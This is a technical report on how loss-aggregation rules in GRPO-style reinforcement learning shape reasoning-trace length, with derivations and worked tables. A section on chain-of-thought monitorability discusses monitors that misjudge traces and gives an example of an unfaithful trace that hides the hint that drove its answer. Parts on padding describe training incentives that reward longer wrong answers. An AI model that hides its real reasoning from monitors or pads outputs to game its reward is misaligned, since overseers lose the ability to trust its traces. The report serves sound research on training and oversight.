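# How loss aggregation in reinforcement learning shapes the length and legibility of reasoning traces

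## What is loss aggregation, and how do the three rules differ?

Loss aggregation is the step in training a neural network that combines many small error signals into one number, the loss, which training is meant to reduce. In a language model, each signal belongs to a *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model writes. The step is trivial when every text has the same length. But in reinforcement learning for reasoning, one answer may have two hundred tokens and another twenty thousand, so the training program needs a rule for how much a token in each answer counts. Three rules are in common use, and the choice among them can change how long a model's answers become.

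Most of those tokens belong to the *reasoning trace* (or chain of thought), the text that a model writes before its final answer. Developers and safety researchers read these traces, or have other models read them, to find errors and signs of misconduct. A rule that changes the length of the trace therefore changes how much text there is to read. The evidence on whether it also makes these problems easier or harder to find comes from different experiments.

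### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

The training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or a coding task with tests. For each prompt, the model generates a *response*, which consists of the reasoning trace and the final answer. The program then returns a reward. In *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and −1 otherwise, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

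A single reward carries little information, since a correct answer to an easy problem is no achievement. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by comparison. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and these form a *group*. Each response then gets an *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse than its group it scored:

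$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the $G$ responses in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. If two of four responses are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

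The *policy gradient* turns the advantage into a change in the model. For each token the model wrote, there is a direction in which to nudge the model's parameters that would make that token more likely next time. The program, as Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, explains it, finds this direction token by token and scales it by how good the outcome was. For one response of $L_i$ tokens that gives

$$A_i \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \nabla \log p_{i,t}$$

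where $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after the question and the tokens before it, and $\nabla$ marks the direction that raises it. A positive advantage makes every token of the response more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. Programs often take several such steps on the same batch of responses, and *clipping* stops a token from contributing once its probability has moved too far, commonly about 20 percent, in the direction of the push.

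### Why there is a choice to make

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the importance of the aggregation rule to a mismatch between the reward, which applies to the whole response, and the model's updates, which are made token by token. In GRPO, every token in a response shares the same advantage, so a mistaken step in a response that reaches the correct answer is reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gives each token its own advantage by training a second network to estimate how promising the text looks at each point. GRPO drops that network, which is about as large as the model and uses a lot of memory.

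When a whole response receives a single advantage, the program applies it to every token, so an 800-token response contributes 800 terms to the loss and a 200-token response contributes 200. The aggregation rule determines whether the longer response then counts four times as much.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the derivation of the policy gradient leaves that sum unchanged. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) work through the derivation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and conclude that a response's length should not appear in the objective.

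There is still a practical reason to divide by length, which is that long sums are noisy. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a model with 7 billion parameters write 128 responses to one maths question and computing the undivided gradient of each. The squared distance from the average gradient grew in proportion to the response's length. A few very long responses in a batch can therefore distort an update, and dividing by length limits their effect.

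### The three rules

The loss of token $t$ in response $i$, written $\ell_{i,t}$, is the advantage times the clipped change in probability, with a minus sign because training minimises the loss.

The *sequence mean* averages the token losses within each response and then averages over the responses. It is the rule of the original GRPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{G\,L_i} \qquad \text{weight of a token: } \frac{1}{G\,L_i}$$

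The *token mean* adds up all token losses and divides by the number of tokens. It is DAPO's rule:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{j} L_j}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\ell_{i,t} \qquad \text{weight of a token: } \frac{1}{\sum_{j} L_j}$$

*Constant normalization* adds up all token losses and divides by a number that stays fixed throughout training. Liu and colleagues proposed it as part of Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right":

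$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{const}} = \frac{1}{G\,C}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\ell_{i,t} \qquad \text{weight of a token: } \frac{1}{G\,C}$$

The constant $C$ is usually the *length cap*, the maximum number of tokens allowed in a response during training. Other constants also work and change only the step size.

The three rules differ by a single line of code, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, introduces the choice between them as one that most people do not know they are making. Inconsistent naming adds to the confusion. *ARLArena* (2026) calls the sequence mean "seq-mean-token-mean", *Learning When to Think* (2026) shortens that to SMTM, and Huang and colleagues call it "sequence aggregation".

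The term "token mean" also refers to two different calculations. DAPO's formula divides by the number of tokens in one group, whereas the code in *What Broke & Why* divides by the number in the whole batch, which holds many groups. If a batch has two prompts, one with 2,000 tokens of responses and the other with 400, dividing by group gives each prompt half of the total weight, while dividing by batch gives the first prompt 83 percent. Dividing by batch therefore lets length shift weight between problems as well as between responses to the same problem.

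### Where the rules come from

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024 with a formula that already divided by response length. Its training run sampled 64 responses per question and capped each at 1,024 tokens. A year later, DAPO allowed 20,480 tokens, so response lengths could vary far more.

Dividing by response length is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations of PPO for language models that they examined, although the PPO objective, as they write it, has a plain sum there. They conjecture that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Pretraining code packs text into windows of a fixed length, so taking the mean over a window divides by a constant, which does no harm. Responses vary in length, so the same operation divides by a different number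 each time. The explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues do not trace the history of the code.

The two alternatives to the sequence mean appeared within a week of each other in March 2025, DAPO on the 17th and Dr. GRPO on the 21st. *DAPO* argues that the sequence mean gives tokens in long responses too little weight, so the model learns too little from good long solutions and training fails to suppress the gibberish and repetition in bad ones. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, argue that dividing by response length makes the update a biased estimate of the gradient that training is supposed to follow. Dr. GRPO also drops the standard deviation from the advantage, a separate change that affects any comparison of the two full methods.

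### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a model writes four responses to a maths problem. Two are correct, with 200 and 600 tokens, and two are wrong, with 400 and 800. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the constant $C$ is 1,000. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages would be half as large, but the example keeps them at ±1 so that only the divisor varies. Each cell gives the weight of each token and, in brackets, the weight of the whole response.

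| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Sequence mean | Token mean | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 200 | +1 | 0.00125 (0.25) | 0.0005 (0.1) | 0.00025 (0.05) |
| Correct, long | 600 | +1 | 0.00042 (0.25) | 0.0005 (0.3) | 0.00025 (0.15) |
| Wrong, short | 400 | −1 | 0.00063 (0.25) | 0.0005 (0.2) | 0.00025 (0.1) |
| Wrong, long | 800 | −1 | 0.00031 (0.25) | 0.0005 (0.4) | 0.00025 (0.2) |
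| All four | 2,000 | | (1) | (1) | (0.5) |

The sequence mean gives all four responses equal weight, so a token in the 200-token response weighs four times as much as a token in the 800-token one. *Learning When to Think* rejects the rule for this reason. It trains a model to switch between a brief and a long mode of reasoning, and the sequence mean would give the least weight to tokens in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

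The columns for the token mean and the constant have the same proportions because, within one group, the two rules differ only by an overall factor. Here that factor is one half, since the average response has 500 tokens and $C$ is 1,000. This is presumably why Huang and colleagues classify both DAPO and Dr. GRPO as "token aggregation". The rules behave differently when lengths change from one group to the next. If all four responses were half as long, the token mean would double the weight of each token to 0.001, keeping the group's total at 1. The constant would leave each token's weight at 0.00025, so the group's total would fall to 0.25.

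The token mean also shifts weight towards the wrong responses. It puts 0.6 of the weight on them and 0.4 on the correct ones, because the wrong ones are longer, whereas the sequence mean puts 0.5 on each side. GRPO centres the advantages so that the two sides cancel, but *EviRover* (2026) points out that the token mean undoes this whenever length and advantage are correlated.

At the first step on a fresh batch, before any probabilities have moved, the loss of these four responses is 0 under the sequence mean, 0.2 under the token mean and 0.1 under the constant. These differences can puzzle someone watching a training run, because the model is equally good in all three cases. The loss value doesn't measure performance, and the gradient of the loss determines how the model changes.

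### Influence and incentive

In the table, the token mean gives the longest response the most weight, but that response is wrong, so the weight goes into making it less likely. The table therefore doesn't show what each rule encourages. This report uses *influence* to mean the size of one response's contribution to one update, and *incentive* to mean a pull on the model's behaviour that remains after averaging the update over many samples.

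All tokens of a response share one advantage, so giving each of them the weight $w_i$ has the same effect as multiplying the advantage of the whole response by $w_i$. Leaving clipping aside, the update from a group is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i A_i \, \nabla \log P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of the whole response. The weight per token therefore works like an adjustment to the score, and that is where to look for incentives. The figure in brackets, the weight per token times the length, is a rough guide to influence.

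Constant normalization gives long responses more influence on the model without creating an incentive to write them. Suppose that long responses are correct exactly as often as short ones. A long response moves the model more than a short one does, but the push is upward in some groups and downward in others, and over many groups the pushes cancel. They cancel because probabilities must add up to one, so pushing up everything the model might write, each response in proportion to its probability, changes nothing on average. The remaining pull is toward whatever earns reward. If longer reasoning produces more correct answers, the model will still learn to write more, as it should.

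The sequence mean does create an incentive for longer wrong responses. In the example, the wrong response with 400 tokens has an adjusted score of −0.00063, and the one with 800 tokens has −0.00031. The checker gave both the same reward, but the longer one receives half the penalty. The same bias occurs in every group whose wrong responses differ in length, and more samples will not remove it.

The token mean is harder to classify as neutral because each response's own length is part of the divisor that all responses in its group share.

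Uneven influence among responses is a problem even when it averages out. Under the token mean, a group with three responses of 200 tokens and one of 8,000 puts 93 percent of its weight on the long one. By a standard measure (one divided by the sum of the squared shares), the program then learns from the equivalent of about 1.15 responses, although it generated four. *EviRover* cites this concentration as one argument against using the token mean for agents, whose runs vary enormously in length.

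The trade-off is between bias and variance, according to He and colleagues. Under their assumptions, the sequence mean is never noisier, relative to the size of the update, than the token mean and the constant, which are equally noisy. For the four lengths in the example, their formulas make those two rules about 14 percent noisier than the sequence mean. Their account of bias is less useful here because it calculates the average update as if lengths were fixed, so dividing by length only shrinks the steps as responses grow. But length is part of what the model produces, and it varies together with the gradient. An incentive to write more or less can only come from that relationship, so their calculation leaves out any such incentive.

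### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

If training makes reasoning traces longer or shorter, the effect on a reader depends on what the reader wants from them. There are at least three separate properties to consider.

*Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow the trace. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model grade it from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). A confused or mistaken argument can still score 4 if a person can follow it. The scale does not penalise wordiness, so *padding* (tokens that lengthen a response without helping to reach the answer) lowers the score only when it makes the trace harder to follow. The grader found some of the few traces that lost points "repetitive and circular". A second grade, for *coverage*, measures whether the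 trace contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. When Emmons and colleagues deleted paragraphs from good traces, coverage dropped, but the remaining text often stayed as legible as before.

*Faithfulness* is how far the trace reports what determined the answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes a remark that a professor favours answer C. The model picks C because of the remark, but writes a tidy derivation of C that never mentions the professor. The trace is legible but unfaithful. It is difficult to establish whether a real trace is faithful, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a chain of reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard, requiring that the model's internal activity encode the content of the stated step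 and that this encoding help cause the output.

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor that reads the trace can predict or detect a property of the model's behaviour. It is always relative to a particular monitor and property. For example, the tidy derivation of C is useless to a monitor that looks for deference to authority, but may be very useful to one that checks whether the model used a certain theorem. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a set of tests that Guan and colleagues built around this idea in 2025. In one kind of test, the experimenters change the model's input, check whether its behaviour changes, and then see whether a monitor can infer a matching change in the reasoning.

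A monitor can misjudge a trace even when the trace is readable and complete. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models grade a smaller model's analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. It graded 42 percent of 59 test cases correctly, while giving every analysis the most common grade would have been correct for 53 percent. In one case, the smaller model claimed that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. All three jurors accepted the explanation, but two human experts rejected it because the functions involved all stop at the first null character.

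A monitor can also succeed without information from the trace. In a second study, Li and colleagues used hints much like the professor's remark. A monitor correctly distinguished the cases where the hint had changed the answer from those where it had not, but a rule based only on the final answer did just as well.

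## What does averaging within each response reward?

The sequence mean rewards a correct response more if it is short and penalizes a wrong response less if it is long. These preferences come from the division by length, not from the reward itself. Liu and colleagues note that many researchers saw the steady increase in response length in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its own work. They argue that dividing by length may account for part of the increase.

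### The effective reward

Count a correct response as $R = 1$ and a wrong one as $R = 0$, and let $b$ be the average reward of the group, which is then just the share of correct responses. Leave out the standard deviation for now, since it is the same for the whole group. Each response has the advantage $R - b$, and the sequence mean divides it by the response's length $L$. Training therefore proceeds as if the checker had returned

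$$\frac{R - b}{L}$$

This effective reward is $(1-b)/L$ for a correct response, which is positive and shrinks as the response grows. For a wrong response it is $-b/L$, which is negative and moves towards zero as the response grows.

Padding a response from 400 to 800 tokens therefore halves its effective reward if it is correct, or its penalty if it is wrong, as in the earlier example of four responses. *What Broke & Why* advises practitioners to suspect the reduced penalty when responses keep getting longer and accuracy stays flat.

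Padding a wrong response moves its per-token penalty toward zero but never turns it into a reward, so any correct response still beats any wrong one. Each doubling in length also reduces the penalty by less. If half of the group is correct, going from 400 to 800 tokens lowers it by 0.000625, while going from 8,000 to 16,000 lowers it by only 0.00003.

### Selection without intention

The model generates responses of various lengths, partly by chance, and each update makes some of them more likely relative to others. This can produce the effect even if the model has no representation of the penalty. Some descriptions make the effect sound like a strategy. For example, *R²PO* (2026), which proposes an alternative to GRPO, says that incorrect answers tend to grow "to minimize token-level penalties".

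The process resembles natural selection, and in the simplest case it follows the same equation. Suppose that training could move the probability of each response separately. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, shows that the shares would then follow the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which a type spreads if its fitness is above average:

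$$\text{change in } p_i \;\propto\; p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

$p_i$ is the probability of response $i$, $f_i$ is its effective reward and $\bar f$ is the average effective reward. The table shows the effect of one large step (size 400) on a model that can give three responses to a problem.

| Response | Effective reward | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens | +0.00125 | 50% | 72% |
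| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.00125 | 25% | 11% |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −0.000625 | 25% | 17% |

Both wrong responses become rarer, but the short one declines faster. The average wrong response therefore grows from 600 to 644 tokens, although no single response has changed. The average over all responses falls from 500 to 469, because correct responses are short here and become more common. So an increase in the average length of wrong responses doesn't show that the model writes more overall.

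A real network can't cleanly separate correct responses from wrong ones, because it uses the same parameters for all prompts and often can't predict midway through a solution that the answer will be wrong. The pressure to stop sooner, from correct responses, and the pressure to continue, from wrong ones, therefore affect many of the same behaviors.

### Does it shorten easy problems and lengthen hard ones?

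Researchers often summarise the sequence mean as shortening responses to easy problems and lengthening responses to hard ones. The reasoning is that most responses to a hard problem are wrong, so the incentive to make wrong responses longer should dominate. This summary appears in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (Xiao, Gan and colleagues, 2025).

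The argument counts the wrong responses but overlooks how little each one weighs. When most responses are wrong, being wrong is close to average, so each wrong response has a small advantage in absolute terms. For a group of eight, with GRPO's division by the standard deviation put back in, the advantages are:

| Correct responses | Each correct one | Each wrong one | All correct ones | All wrong ones |
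|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −2.65 |
| 4 of 8 | +1 | −1 | +4 | −4 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +2.65 | −2.65 |

In each group, the advantages of right and wrong answers always have equal and opposite totals. The individual response pulled most strongly towards length is a rare wrong answer to an easy problem, which is the reverse of what the summary suggests. A problem that the model never solves exerts no pull, because every advantage in the group is zero.

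The replicator equation also shows what happens to the average length of all responses to a prompt. The change equals the covariance between length and effective reward. Length times effective reward is just $R - b$, which averages to zero, so only one term remains:

$$\text{change in } \bar L \;\propto\; \bar L \; b(1-b)\,\bigl(m_{\text{wrong}} - m_{\text{correct}}\bigr)$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average length, and $m$ is the average of $1/L$ among the wrong or the correct responses. The success rate appears only in $b(1-b)$, which is the same at 10 percent as at 90 percent, so it affects the speed of the change but not its direction.

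Whether responses grow or shrink depends on their lengths, and especially on the short responses, since they dominate an average of $1/L$. Suppose that all correct responses to a problem have 500 tokens, while half of the wrong ones have 200 and half have 1,400. Under the sequence mean, responses lengthen as the model improves, even though wrong responses are longer on average (800 tokens). Each token in a 200-token wrong response gets seven times the penalty of a token in a 1,400-token one, so training mostly removes the short wrong responses and leaves the long ones.

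*Cliff* (2026), which proposes a method that treats the reasoning before and after the first mistake differently, reaches a similar conclusion about GRPO. It counts how strongly an update pushes up the tokens that continue a response against the token that ends it, and finds a net push of

$$N\sigma\,(L_{\text{correct}} - L_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $N$ is the size of the group, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its rewards, and the two lengths are averages. Responses grow if the correct ones are longer than the wrong ones, whatever the difficulty. The formula leaves out the division by length, so it describes GRPO without the sequence mean. With the divisor, averages of $1/L$ take the place of average lengths, as above.

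Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't make the summary accurate either. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, this division changes a prompt's weight from $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. The weight rises by a factor of about 4.6 both for very hard prompts that the model solves 5 percent of the time and for very easy ones that it solves 95 percent of the time, compared with a factor of 2 for prompts it solves half the time.

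Some experimental evidence supports the summary as a description of what happens in training. Xiao and colleagues sorted the problems in Geometry 3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams, by how often a vision-language model solved them in eight attempts. Training only on hard problems (solved in at most 25 percent of attempts) made responses much longer and barely improved accuracy, while training only on easy ones (at least 75 percent) made responses shorter and improved accuracy. They attribute the difference to the division by length, but they didn't train a version without it for comparison.

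The data could have produced the same pattern through the reward alone, if longer attempts at hard problems are more often correct. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a vision-language model with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also averages within responses. Its responses collapsed in length on one dataset but grew when they added a set of harder maths problems, with the loss function unchanged. They also concede that in GRPO the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance, so the length bias has little effect there. They consider it more serious in GSPO, whose clipping removes more of the wrong responses than of the correct ones.

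The easy-hard pattern may well be real, then, but the divisor alone doesn't explain it.

### When does the update lower the success rate?

Rewarding short correct responses can favour a quick method over a more accurate one. Suppose a model uses three methods equally often. A quick method takes 200 tokens and is right 60 percent of the time, a slower one takes 1,000 tokens and is right 80 percent of the time, and a poor one takes 500 tokens and is right 10 percent of the time. The average success rate is 50 percent, so the methods' average effective rewards are +0.0005, +0.0003 and −0.0008 respectively, and the update favours the quick method over the slower one. In this case the distortion corrects itself, because the average success rate rises as the poor method becomes rarer, and the quick method's effective reward turns negative once that average passes 60 percent.

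Schwab asks when the distortion is large enough to make a model worse. The paper deals with agents that get a single attempt at each request, for instance because a web page has changed or a payment has gone through. There is no group to compare with, so the program compares each reward with the average over a batch of different requests. If $J$ is the success rate and $\nabla J$ the direction that raises it fastest, the expected update is proportional to

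$$c\,\nabla J + J(1-J)\,(C_+ - C_-)$$

The number $c$ is positive because it is a weighted average of the mean of $1/L$ among successes and its mean among failures. The first term is therefore the training that the developers want, at a different step size, and the second term is the distortion. $C_+$ is the covariance, among successes, between $1/L$ and the direction that makes a response more likely, so it points towards short successes. $C_-$ is the same covariance among failures, but the minus sign reverses its direction, so it points towards long failures.

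Averaging within each response can distort the direction of the update only when lengths vary among the successes or among the failures. If all successes have one length and all failures have another, both covariances are zero and the direction is correct, even if failures are ten times as long.

The distortion and $\nabla J$ both contain the factor $J(1-J)$, since $\nabla J$ equals $J(1-J)$ times the difference between the average direction among successes and the average direction among failures. The factor is largest at a 50 percent success rate and shrinks both terms alike as the rate approaches 0 or 1, so it does not change the size of the distortion relative to $\nabla J$.

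A small enough update is sure to improve success when the distortion is smaller than $c\,\nabla J$. A larger distortion can still be harmless if it points in a useful direction. Schwab gives an example of a harmful distortion, in which a model has three possible outcomes and an adjustable score for each. The last column shows the change in probability per unit of step size.

| Outcome | Probability | Length | Effective reward | Change in probability |
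|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.1 | 100 | −0.009 | +0.0003 |
| Short success | 0.1 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.0014 |
| Long success | 0.8 | 100 | +0.001 | −0.0017 |

The success rate is 0.9, so a success has an advantage of only 0.1. Dividing by 100 gives the long success an effective reward of 0.001, well below the average of 0.0099. The update therefore lowers the long success's score by 0.0071. It lowers the failure's score by only 0.0019, because an ordinary gradient step moves rare outcomes less. The long success loses more probability than the short one gains, and the difference goes to the failure, so the model fails more often after the update even though every success had a positive advantage and every failure a negative one.

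With the example's probabilities, the expected update lowers the success rate only if the long outcomes are more than about 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab also checked 1,176 combinations of probabilities. None produced a harmful update at a length ratio of 10 or less, 3 did at a ratio of 20, and 156 (13 percent) did at a ratio of 100. Correct responses to the same hard maths problem probably don't often differ that much in length. Such large differences are more likely for an agent that can finish in one step or in a hundred.

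The example also depends on how the model stores its probabilities. If training could change each outcome's probability separately, as in the replicator equation, the failure would lose probability and the success rate would rise. Schwab proves that this holds whenever every response is definitely right or wrong and training can change each response's probability separately. Language models don't meet the second condition, because their responses share parameters.

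The problem remains when responses are compared only with others to the same prompt, as in GRPO. The three-outcome example has only one request, so the batch average is also the group average, and the same arithmetic applies to GRPO apart from the standard deviation. Schwab also simulated a small agent with three kinds of request and nine parameters. The initial update pointed the wrong way whether each reward was compared with the batch average or with the exact average for its own kind of request.

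In the simulation, training with the divisor did worse than training without it at first, but better in the long run. The agent started with an average reward of 0.855. In batches of 32, after 512 attempts, training with the divisor had lowered the average by 0.004, and training without it had raised the average by 0.021. After 8,192 attempts, the average was 0.971 with the divisor and 0.955 without. The late advantage also appeared at half and at double the step size. A bad initial direction therefore doesn't imply a worse final model, at least in a system this small.

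### Training on only correct or only wrong responses

If the effective reward describes real training, wrong responses should get longer and correct ones shorter. A small measurement in *R²PO* found that after 100 steps of GRPO, the average wrong answer to 100 grade-school maths problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at 212. The growth in wrong answers fits the padding argument, but a simpler explanation could also account for it. As a model improves, it stops failing on easier problems, so the remaining wrong answers come from harder ones, which may take more text whether or not the answer is right.

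Two studies from 2025 separate the two halves by removing one kind of response from training. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, sampled five responses per prompt and trained on the correct ones only, on the wrong ones only, or on both with equal weight. One of their tasks was Countdown, in which a player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the results on Countdown were:

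| Training | Accuracy | Length of wrong responses | Length of correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.4% | Falls, then rises substantially | Rises slightly |
| Correct and wrong | 65.9% | Falls, then rises substantially | Rises slightly |
| Correct only | 53.6% | Stays close to that of correct ones | Roughly constant |
| Wrong only | 0% | Not reported | Not reported |

Wrong responses grew longer only when training included wrong responses, as the padding argument predicts. The argument also predicts that correct responses will get shorter, but they didn't in any of the three runs with reported lengths.

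Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to sharing the advantage equally among tokens and scaling by length. Their experiment can't separate this from other causes, because dropping the wrong responses removes the whole penalty for being wrong along with its dilution, and no run keeps the wrong responses while removing the divisor. It's also unclear whether the divisor was active. They don't name the aggregation setting in their code, and the simplified gradient they give for their method has one weight for all correct responses and another for all wrong ones, regardless of length. If the code matched that formula, wrong responses grew without any division by length.

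Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of the divisor. They took models that already wrote long reasoning traces and trained them on about 40,000 maths questions, with a length cap of 8,192 tokens. They computed the advantages from the full group as usual, then left either the correct or the wrong responses out of the update. The 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved 28.8 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a maths competition. It solved 35.0 percent after training on only the wrong responses, 34.0 percent after training on only the correct ones, and 36.4 percent after training on both.

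Mu and colleagues measured these scores with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response, then repeated the test with a limit of 8,192. The drop in accuracy is an indirect measure of length, because a model that relies on long responses loses more. They also repeated the training with the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues proposed to remove the length bias. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the tighter limit on AIME and AMC 2023, an easier competition.

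| Test and training | Wrong only | Correct only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, standard GRPO | 5.26 | 3.75 | 1.51 |
| AIME, length bias removed | 4.90 | 3.70 | 1.20 |
| AMC, standard GRPO | 4.76 | 2.41 | 2.35 |
| AMC, length bias removed | 4.24 | 2.56 | 1.68 |

With standard GRPO, the model that trained on wrong responses lost more, as the padding argument predicts. But about 80 percent of the difference on AIME and 70 percent on AMC remained after the length bias was removed. The part that disappeared is close to the noise. When Mu and colleagues repeated the same evaluation four times on another model of this size, averaging 64 runs each time, the scores differed by up to 0.78 points on AIME and 0.47 on AMC.

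The length cap could also explain the remaining difference. Every correct response in training had to reach its answer within 8,192 tokens, so a model that learns only from those responses learns to finish within that limit, whatever the divisor.

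## What do the token mean and the constant divisor reward?

With a constant divisor, training favours longer or shorter responses only where length correlates with correctness. The token mean has almost the same effect when it is taken over a large batch, but the match is weaker over a small group. Huang and colleagues nevertheless call the token mean biased, and several papers propose repairs. Much of the disagreement comes from using "bias" in two senses.

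### Why the constant leaves length alone

Take a single prompt. The model's success rate on it is the sum of $P \cdot R$ over everything the model might write, where $P$ is the probability of a response and $R$ its reward (1 or 0). The gradient of that sum is the sum of $R\,\nabla P$, and since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, it equals the average of $R\,\nabla \log P$ over the model's own responses. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward changes nothing on average, because the probabilities always add up to one and their gradients therefore add up to zero. So

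$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla \log P\big] = \nabla\,(\text{success rate})$$

The equation has no length term, and constant normalization divides its left side by a fixed number, which changes the size of the expected update but not its direction.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to weight responses in reinforcement learning, points out that the argument needs a baseline that does not depend on the response. The group average depends on it slightly, since it includes the response's own reward. This is harmless because, by Schwab's calculation, it only multiplies the expected update by $1 - 1/G$, which is 15/16 for a group of 16.

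Dr. GRPO also leaves out the standard deviation. If a program keeps it, training raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts instead of the average success rate $p$, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Both averages peak when the model solves every prompt, and both rise with the success rate on any single prompt, but they weight prompts differently during training.

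In the earlier example of three methods, averaging within responses favoured the quick method (right 60 percent of the time) over the slow one (80 percent). With a constant divisor, only the difference from the average success rate of 50 percent matters. The quick method scores +0.1 and the slow one +0.3, and both are divided by the same number, so the update favours the slow method three times as strongly.

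The average length of responses can still change. If training could adjust each response's probability separately, the change would be

$$\text{change in } \bar L \;\propto\; b(1-b)\,\frac{L_{\text{correct}} - L_{\text{wrong}}}{C}$$

where the two lengths are averages. *Cliff*, which found the same dependence, concludes that a model has no way to raise the objective by lengthening alone. In the earlier example where the sequence mean lengthened responses even though the wrong ones were longer on average (800 tokens against 500), the constant shortens them, because the wrong responses become rarer.

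A constant divisor doesn't change the average length of wrong responses. With a constant of 500 and the same step size as in the earlier table of one large update, correct responses would go from 50 to 70 percent and each kind of wrong response from 25 to 15 percent, so the wrong ones would still average 600 tokens. In that table, the sequence mean raised their average from 600 to 644 tokens.

This neutrality also means that training puts no pressure on the model to remove existing padding. The update reinforces a correct response with 400 wasted tokens exactly as much as a correct response without them. It also reinforces unhelpful habits that accompany a useful method. If a model's more careful method happens to begin by restating the question at length, the restating becomes more common along with the method. The reward itself can still favor shorter responses. If the checker marks a response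 as wrong because it hit the length cap, training rewards finishing within the cap.

Long responses influence each update more than short ones, but less than their token counts suggest. The squared deviation that He and colleagues measured grows in proportion to length, so the deviation grows with the square root of length. An 800-token response moves the model about twice as far as a 200-token one, even though it is four times as long. Most of that extra movement is noise. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as accepting higher variance in exchange for less bias.

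### When the token mean is the same rule

Within one group, the token mean and the constant divisor give updates that differ only by a scale factor, as the four-response example showed. The same holds for a whole batch if the program divides once by the number of tokens in the batch. The two updates then point in the same direction, and the token-mean update is larger by a factor of $C$ divided by the average response length.

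Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, leave Dr. GRPO out of their experiments on the grounds that it differs from DAPO's rule only by a factor that is constant within each group. The argument is correct for one group, but it doesn't hold for a batch of many groups if the program divides each group's loss by that group's token count, because the factor then varies from prompt to prompt.

In that case the expected update for a prompt is roughly $\nabla p / \bar L$, where $\bar L$ is the average length of its responses. Each update still points in the right direction, but for the same gain in success rate, it is fifty times as large for a prompt with 100-token responses as for one with 5,000-token responses. When two prompts push the shared parameters in different directions, the one with shorter responses therefore tends to have more effect, although brevity itself isn't rewarded.

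The token mean also retains a weak form of the sequence mean's incentive to lengthen wrong responses, because each response's length is part of the divisor. If one wrong response in a group of 16 equally long responses doubles in length, the divisor grows by a sixteenth and the penalty on each of that response's tokens falls by 6 percent, compared with 50 percent under the sequence mean. Huang and colleagues train on batches of 128 prompts with 16 responses each. If the divisor covers all 2,048 responses, the reduction is only 0.05 percent, which is too small to matter in practice.

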